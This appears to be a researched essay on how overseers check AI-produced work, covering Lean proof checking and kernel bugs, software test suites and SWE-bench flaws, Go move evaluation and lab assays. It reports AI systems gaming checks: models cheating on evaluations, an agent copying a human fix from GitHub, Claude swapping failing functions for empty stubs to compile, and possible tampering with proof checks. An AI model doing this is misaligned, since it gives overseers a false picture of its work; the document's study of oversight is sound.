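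A written proof can be wrong even if the formal proof that accompanies it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI system told to produce Lean code that compiles may change the argument by repairing or replacing incorrect steps. They conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. A mismatch between the two proofs matters a great deal to someone who plans to reuse an argument from the paper, but hardly matters to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the formal statement is right.

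### Confirming a proof and understanding it

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³ respectively, and for decades nobody managed to lower either exponent. Computer scientists hypothesized that neither can be lowered, and used these two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard as well.

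Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², ignoring constant factors that may favour the old method.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It instead developed the central algorithm, in a 16-million-token session without human input. Anthropic gave the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they simplified and extended it. After they finished the paper, Anthropic had a model verify the main results in Lean. The two experts had worked through the argument before any proof checker checked it, whereas the Riemann hypothesis result was confirmed in a day and is still being explained.

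Their work also produced knowledge that a kernel check would not have provided. The algorithm adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. The two authors had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed, and their paper identifies the features that make this identity suitable. They could also work out which other problems become easier. The result gives a faster algorithm for comparing two tree-shaped structures, as biologists do with RNA, but not for deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, because the known translation turns 3SUM into the line problem, not the reverse. Other researchers can build on this work, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

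For some purposes, it is enough to know that a result is true. Later in October OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the exponential-time hypothesis, another assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles, is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the author had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". A researcher deciding whether to keep building on the hypothesis needs to know little more than whether it is false. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels papers by how well people understand them, and its label there is "Human understanding: some parts".

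Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from several AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

People can also confirm a proof by hand without understanding it. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript, but he writes that he "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof.

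### How the check fails

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that in certain nested definitions the kernel dropped some parts of an expression before checking them, so someone could hide something invalid there and derive a contradiction. Kumar had used a week-old copy of nanoda, which had a different bug that its maintainers had just fixed. That copy happened to accept the hidden expression. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example on 28 July.

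Running several checkers therefore protects better against accidental errors than against a capable system searching for a proof that passes, because such a system can look for a combination of bugs. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written just after the Collatz episode, was sceptical of independent checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, partly answers this. A security-focused AI at OpenAI had helped find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, these were bugs that people had searched for, not false theorems that someone had put forward.

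A stronger defence is a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. De Moura describes con-leche, the first such kernel for Lean written in Lean. Its proof shows that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. A compiler bug could still undermine it, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. In addition, Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and con-leche then checked a proof that Claude had helped to find. The fact that nanoda and other checkers accepted the Riemann proof is therefore valuable additional evidence.

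Added axioms are easier to detect, because they appear in the axiom list. AI-written Lean code can also contain instructions that run during compilation and could in principle delete files or tamper with the check. The usual precautions are to compile the code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and to check an exported copy of the proof.

Wrong or missing definitions remain the hardest failure to rule out by machine. Proving familiar facts from a new definition helps, as does using definitions that experts have already vetted. But a formalisation may leave out what makes a result interesting. *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), a follow-up to the 3SUM paper, came with a Lean formalisation that exposed three errors in a draft. The formalisation did not cover running times, although the paper was largely about faster algorithms. The formalisation of the original 3SUM result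 does cover them.

### The five measures

- Delay: minutes to about a day once a formal proof exists. Refereeing a difficult written proof can take years.
- Cost: for most proofs, little more than computer time, and one large server is enough for the Riemann proof. Writing the formal proof used to cost far more, with 20 work-years for Kepler, but AI systems now do much of this work. Experts still have to read the statement, which may be one line or depend on thousands of lines of definitions.
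- Error: very low for the logic, especially with several up-to-date checkers. A wrong statement is now the likelier way for a bad result to pass. Good proofs sometimes fail because of a time limit or an unsupported feature, and a rerun or a newer checker usually fixes this.
- Repeatability: practically unlimited, since anyone can run the same file through the same checkers.
- Coverage: complete for the truth of the formal statement. A proof covers every case the statement mentions, whereas a test of a program covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The check does not show whether the statement says what people meant, why it is true or whether it is worth knowing.

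## Software: programs checked by test suites

A programmer can use a proof assistant to prove that a program is correct, but most programmers instead run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the answers they expect. This takes much less preparation.

### How a test suite works

A test consists of an input, an expected output and a comparison. Here is a Python function that should report whether a year is a leap year, followed by three tests:

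```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after division by 4, so the function returns True for every fourth year. Each `assert` line runs the function on one year and stops the program with an error if the result differs from the expected answer. A test suite is a collection of such tests, often thousands. A change to a program normally passes only if every test passes.

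All three tests pass, but the function is wrong. A century year is a leap year only if it is a multiple of 400, so 1900 was not a leap year and 2100 will not be one, but the function returns True for both. Because it is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, a calendar program could use it for decades before anybody saw a wrong date.

The function gives three wrong answers in every 400 years. A tester would need about 400 random years for a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. In general, if a program passes n tests on random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs of that kind. A programmer who knows the calendar rule can find the fault with a single test, `is_leap(1900)`.

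A test also depends on correct expected answers, which a programmer might look up or take from an older version of the program. If the programmer wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year and writes a test to match, the test will pass a function that makes the same mistake and fail a correct one.

### Measuring the strength of a suite

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It is much narrower than coverage as one of the five measures, since a line can run without anyone checking what it does. The leap-year function has only one working line, so a single test gives it 100% code coverage. Code coverage can therefore show that some code is untested, but not that the tests are good.

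Mutation testing examines the tests more directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, puts one small fault into each, and runs the suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Suppose the tool changes the 4 in the leap-year function to a 2. All three tests still pass, because 2024 and 2000 are even and 2023 is odd. The surviving mutant shows that the suite lacks a test for an even year that isn't a leap year, such as 2022.

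The method is weaker at finding rules the programmer forgot. Every mutant of the leap-year function is a variation on division by 4, so a suite could detect all of them without testing 1900. If the programmer had written the full rule, one mutant would lack the exception for centuries and still pass the three original tests, and the programmer would then see that 1900 was missing from the tests.

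Mutation testing also takes far more computing than a normal test run. Running a ten-minute suite on 1,000 mutants takes one machine about a week. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and somebody has to identify and exclude them.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

AI companies have relied heavily on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to measure how well their systems program. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The tests in the first set failed before the human fix and should now pass. The second set contains regression tests, which passed before and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else.

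OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws all the same. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

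- In 35.5%, the tests reject working solutions because they require one particular implementation. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests require something that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three.
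- The remaining 5.1% have other problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500 even if the other 362 are flawless. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%, partly because every task comes from a fix that the project's maintainers accepted. But the tests written for a good fix can still reject other good fixes, and this is the kind of flaw OpenAI found most often.

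OpenAI also looked for contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was missing from the description but appeared in the project's release notes, and the model's reasoning drew on those notes.

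Flawed tasks lower scores, while contamination raises them. A system that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%, but contamination lets a system pass some of the flawed ones too. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show real improvement.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too weak to catch incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review did so for 4.1%. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, they must have passed some of the broken ones too.

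### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Even a sound test checks only what a program does. Maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into a project, also care whether others will be able to read and extend the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with this kind of judgment.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge as written. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had a fault in its main function.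 METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each acceptable.

The sample was small, and METR's staff had done the reviewing. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the benchmark's tests.

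Maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the automatic scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores.

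The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the bug. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after maintainers comment. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

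METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted actual wrong rejections. METR's maintainers could also refuse a working solution for poor style, and its sample was small and came from only three projects.

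### Cheating on tests

An AI system can also pass a test without doing the task. For example, it could replace the body of the leap-year function with `return year in (2000, 2024)`, which passes all three tests but contains no calendar rule. A system with enough access might instead change the tests, switch off the part of the program that fails, or copy a published answer. In METR's 2025 study, the agent could not see the tests, but in several runs it found the human solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR excluded those runs.

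METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that models cheated in its evaluations even though they were aware that users did not want this. In the underlying count, published in June 2025, OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks and in fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. The rates probably differ partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Hiding the tests therefore seems to help a great deal, though it did not stop the agent that looked up the answer.

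### Rewriting whole programs

Software companies have long avoided rewriting large programs from scratch. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite that a team expects to finish in nine months may take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. An old program with a thorough test suite is now a good candidate for an AI rewrite, because its tests already define much of what the new version has to do.

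*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The translation cost about $165,000, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

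Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million comparisons. After the first full run, 972 test files contained failures. Two days later, 23 did, and after another day and a half every test passed on Linux. Sumner merged the new version once all tests passed on every platform, after confirming that they were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

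In addition to the tests, at least two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code that one copy wrote, and Sumner read much of the result alongside the original. These checks helped when Claude, told to make the code compile, replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

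The finished rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. One came from an instruction inside a type of internal check that Rust removes from the released version. The instruction was removed with the check, so the fault appeared only in the version that users ran. Another came from a temporary value that Claude had left in place, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19.

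GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that AI agents wrote most of the new version's 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led the work and teammates reviewed it, but no human read every line. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team used automated tests, divided the work into 128 proposed changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Because the team worked in stages, it could find faults in one part before replacing the next. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, thinks a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before AI agents.

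Users of some programs depend on behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic faced this problem when it rewrote in Rust the Python service that connects customers' programs to Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week, but Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that the harder task was checking it. The company checked the new service against the old one, and Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Such a comparison can reveal quirks that nobody thought to test. However, it treats everything the old version does as correct, including its bugs, and it covers only the requests that someone makes.

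### Faults that appear later

Some qualities of a program show only after long use. Bun's last Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time it bundled a certain 60-module project (combined its files for release). Few people would notice the leak after one run, but after 2,000 runs in one process, memory use had reached 6,745 MB. The Rust version levelled off at 609 MB. Developers can test for a leak once they suspect one, and Bun already had many such tests. Even so, Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

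Security faults can remain hidden for longer because ordinary use may never trigger them. Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. It first appeared in a release in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. OpenSSL used the length stated in an incoming message without checking it, so one test with a false length could have exposed the fault within seconds. Shellshock, a fault in the command program Bash, dates from 1989 and became public in 2014. These cases are famous because they were so serious, and most faults are probably found sooner.

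Random tests offer limited protection against attackers, who search for rare inputs that make a program fail. Developers can search for these inputs too, using a fuzzer, a program that continuously generates unusual inputs. Bun's team ran one on the parts of the program that read files and code. In 100 billion runs, it found faults that led to about 15 proposed fixes. The team has also completed 11 rounds of AI security review since the rewrite.

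Maintainability takes longest to check directly, because it depends on how easily people can change the program in later years. A maintainer who refuses badly organised code is predicting that future changes will be difficult. This prediction is based on experience with similar code, and it seems to be fairly noisy, since METR found that maintainers accepted only 68% of changes their own projects had merged. AI systems may change what counts as maintainable if they can work easily with code that people find hard to follow.

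### The five measures

- Delay: seconds to hours for a test suite. Faults in security or behaviour under heavy use can take months or years to appear, and maintainability takes years to judge.
- Cost: usually little more than computer time once the tests exist. Writing good tests takes skilled work, and so does reviewing the code.
- Error: substantial in both directions. At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified had material flaws, most of which could make the tests reject working solutions. Maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that passed.
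- Repeatability: nearly unlimited for the tests, although some give different results on different operating systems or versions of a language. Nobody can fully repeat years of real use.
- Coverage: the behaviour that somebody thought to test, on the inputs they chose. A suite can include tests of speed, memory use and known security problems, but readability and ease of later change remain largely outside it.

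## Games: final scores and the worth of a single move

The rules of a board game settle who has won, so nobody has to write tests for it. Both players accept the result, which arrives within hours, and they can easily play again. According to Holloway's *AlphaGo*, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, regards the board game Go as an objective art, because anyone can come up with an original move and the game then shows whether it worked.

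In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 in Seoul, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

### What a win shows about one move

An overseer usually has to judge a single move, but the result of a game depends on all of its moves. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes a move AlphaGo made early in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. Lee resigned after 280 moves, but that did not settle whether the early move was good, since AlphaGo may have won in spite of it.

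Suppose a good move wins 54% of games from a certain position and a mediocre one wins 51%. An overseer thinks a player's move is equally likely to be good or mediocre, then sees the player win. The win multiplies the odds that the move was good by 54/51, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 50% to 51.4%.

Five games are few even for judging a player. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games 19% of the time. A longer match gives a much more precise estimate. AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, beat the earlier AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. The sampling error on 100 games is about six percentage points either way, so Zero's true win rate against Master was probably between 83% and 95%.

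*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken at face value, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. But a rating that high can only come from games between programs, and a small handicap may narrow the gap a lot. In 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo, a strong open-source program, with a handicap worth roughly one extra move (Lantz, *Go Lives*). Three games are too few to show how much the handicap helped.

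### Playing a position out many times

To rate a single move, a computer can set up the position after the move, play the game to the end many times, and count the wins. It then does the same for an alternative. If a move wins a share p of n such playouts, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two moves above, the true difference is 3 percentage points, and the comparison becomes more reliable as follows:

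| Playouts per move | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the worse move wins more playouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | About 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | About 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | About 1 in 100,000 |

By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the difference 80% of the time requires about 4,360 playouts per move. A computer that finishes ten games a second can complete the playouts for both moves in about 15 minutes.

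Comparing many moves at once also exaggerates the win rate of the one that scores best. If 20 moves each truly win half their games, the luckiest will win about 53% of 1,000 playouts. Running a fresh set of playouts for that move removes the exaggeration.

The rating also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Suppose a move sets a trap, and only one of the opponent's 20 replies avoids it. If the computer chooses replies at random, the move succeeds 95% of the time, but it fails against a competent opponent, who finds the right reply.

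AlphaGo dealt with this by combining playouts with two neural networks. The policy network picked plausible moves, so the search did not waste time on the rest. The value network predicted the chance of winning from a position, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains. The search spent more time on the replies that worked best for each side. In the example of the trap, it would soon concentrate on the one good reply, and the move's rating would fall.

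A value network learns from positions in finished games, each labelled with the eventual winner. A single label is poor evidence about a position, just as one win is poor evidence about a move, but the luck averages out over a very large number of similar positions. The trained network can rate a new position in a fraction of a second, without anyone finishing the game.

### Errors that more playouts do not remove

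A learned estimate can be badly wrong, and Lee won the fourth game partly because of such an error. AlphaGo answered his unexpected move 78 with a mistake. Its value network still put its chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87, according to Hassabis's comments in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016).

Opponents can also look for such errors. In a game shown in *Adversarial policies in Go*, a strong Go program estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248. It lost after its opponent, a program trained to exploit it, captured a large group of its stones at move 273. If a program misjudges a type of position, it will probably misjudge it in every playout, so a thousand playouts can all contain the same error.

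A program's play can sometimes be compared with an exact answer. *Analyzing KataGo*, a 2024 thesis, tested KataGo on endgames small enough for another program to solve completely. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against that solver. Most Go positions are far too complex to solve, but a deeper search can still help. KataGo Books, which collects analysed openings, reports several errors that deeper searches found in the program's quick judgments. Another remedy is to train on the difficult positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a KataGo run that played itself repeatedly from positions in one famous problem. Its developers did not tell it which moves human experts considered best.

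### Move 37

About an hour into the second game, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 in a largely open area on the right of the board, near a single white stone. One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times. That figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78, which turned the fourth game in his favor. An overseer who rejected every move that experts would almost never play would have rejected both moves, although most moves that rare are probably bad.

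Fan Hui, the European champion, also found move 37 odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful. He had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier and had been practising against it ever since, so its style was more familiar to him than to the commentators.

AlphaGo won the game, and opinion changed quickly. Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo had played "a near perfect game" (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*). On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, he says he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

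Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. One win cannot establish that the move was decisive. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives better evidence that it was good, reporting that KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. The commentators' first impression was therefore a worse guide to the move's quality than a rating built from the results of many games. Finding out whether AlphaGo would have lost without the move would require playing out the alternatives.

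Professionals soon began to try other moves they had been taught to avoid. One was an early invasion of the corner, which players had long considered unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo gave away less influence by leaving out some of the usual follow-up moves. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) reports that at least one professional had tried this in an official game by April 2017.

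Go players also improved once they could practise with such programs at home. *Computers and chess masters* reviews a study that found the quality of players' moves was roughly stable until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose for almost two years. A second study found no significant improvement among Korean Army players without access to the program, which suggests that the program caused the gains.

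### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Fan Hui's experience suggests that experts can learn to judge moves that look wrong at first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in chess (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

The researchers first looked for ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network, which turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a line it rated lower. They then looked for the v with the smallest total weight (ignoring signs) for which

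v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(lower-rated)

at every step of the two lines. Such a v marks something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

This produced many candidates, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

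Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
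| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

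The evidence for learning is weaker than the reported standard error implies. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a ratio of about seven. But if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which lowers the ratio to at most 2.7. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without studying the solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

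Some of what a program learns may be harder to teach to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

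### Games with unknown rules

Chess and Go players know the rules before they start. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the set in March 2026, every leading AI system it tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

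By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. In a run on the second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The gap between the two scores shows that a player's score can depend heavily on the test conditions, even when nobody disputes the result of a game.

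### What real decisions lack

ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A computer can play out a Go position under the game's actual rules, but an economist who simulates the pension bill uses a model that may be wrong. The rules of Go also limit what an opponent can do, while nobody can list every way that employers, savers and later governments might respond to the bill.

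A Go player wants to win, while members of the academy may want different things from a pension system. Losing a game also does no harm, so a program can lose thousands of times while it learns. In real strategy, a decision-maker usually sees the result of only one choice and cannot go back and try another.

### The five measures

- Delay: a fraction of a second for a learned estimate, minutes to hours for thousands of playouts, and several hours for a serious game between people.
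- Cost: mostly computer time, and losing does no damage. Tests of large AI models can still be expensive: GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000.
- Error: practically none for the result of a finished game. Ratings of single moves have sampling error, which shrinks with more playouts, and blind spots, which may not.
- Repeatability: nearly unlimited for programs, which can return to exactly the same position. Human opponents get tired and remember earlier games.
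- Coverage: complete for winning a particular game, if winning is all the overseer cares about. A move's rating covers its worth against the kind of play used to test it, and does not explain why the move works.

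## Laboratory science: candidates checked by assay

A laboratory can grow thousands of nearly identical samples and treat each one differently, although a biologist cannot return a living cell to an earlier state the way a Go program can return to an earlier position. The usual check on these samples is an assay, which NCGC, a US government screening centre, defines as a set of reagents that produce a detectable signal.

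### How an assay works

Most large screens use plastic plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells. A robot adds one candidate, usually a chemical compound, to each well except a few that receive controls. The positive control is a substance known to produce the desired effect, and the negative control is often just the liquid used to dissolve the compounds. A machine then measures a signal, such as light or growth, in every well. A candidate whose signal passes a chosen threshold is a hit, and the laboratory tests it again.

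*Reduced Maintenance DNA Methylation Thresholds Enable Sensitive Reporter Assays* describes a typical screen. The researchers were looking for compounds to block two proteins that help cells copy chemical marks on their DNA. A dispenser put 1,000 cells into each of 384 wells. The next day a robot added 10 nanolitres of a compound to each well, and after another 72 hours a reader measured the light produced by an enzyme in the cells. A batch therefore takes about four days, regardless of how many plates the robot can handle. The team also ran a quality-control plate after every eight test plates.

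The threshold for a hit determines how many useless compounds pass by chance. *A novel pan-fungal screening platform for antifungal drug discovery* scores each compound by how many standard deviations its result lies from the average of all samples. It treats a score of −1.96 or lower as reduced fungal growth with 95% confidence, and −2.58 or lower as 99%. If a library contained 10,000 useless compounds and the noise followed a normal distribution, about 250 would pass the first threshold by chance and about 50 the second. Since useful compounds are rare, these false hits can easily outnumber them in the first screen.

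Repeating the test removes most flukes. The *Assay Guidance Manual*, a standard reference for drug screening, recommends at least duplicate measurements because they reduce false positives and false negatives. Repetition does not catch a compound that glows by itself, because it will glow every time. Confirmation should therefore include a second assay with a different kind of signal. It should also cover several doses, since a real effect normally grows with the dose.

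### The Z′ score

Before screening anything, a laboratory needs to know whether the assay can tell a strong effect from none. The usual measure is

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn)/|μp − μn|,

where μp and μn are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations.

Suppose the positive control gives an average of 100 units of light with a standard deviation of 5, and the negative control gives 20 with a standard deviation of 3. Then Z′ = 1 − 3(5 + 3)/80 = 0.7. Three standard deviations below the positive average is 85, and three above the negative average is 29. The gap between 29 and 85 is 56 units, which is 0.7 of the 80 units between the averages. If both standard deviations doubled, Z′ would fall to 0.4. If Z′ is below zero, the three-standard-deviation ranges around the two averages overlap.

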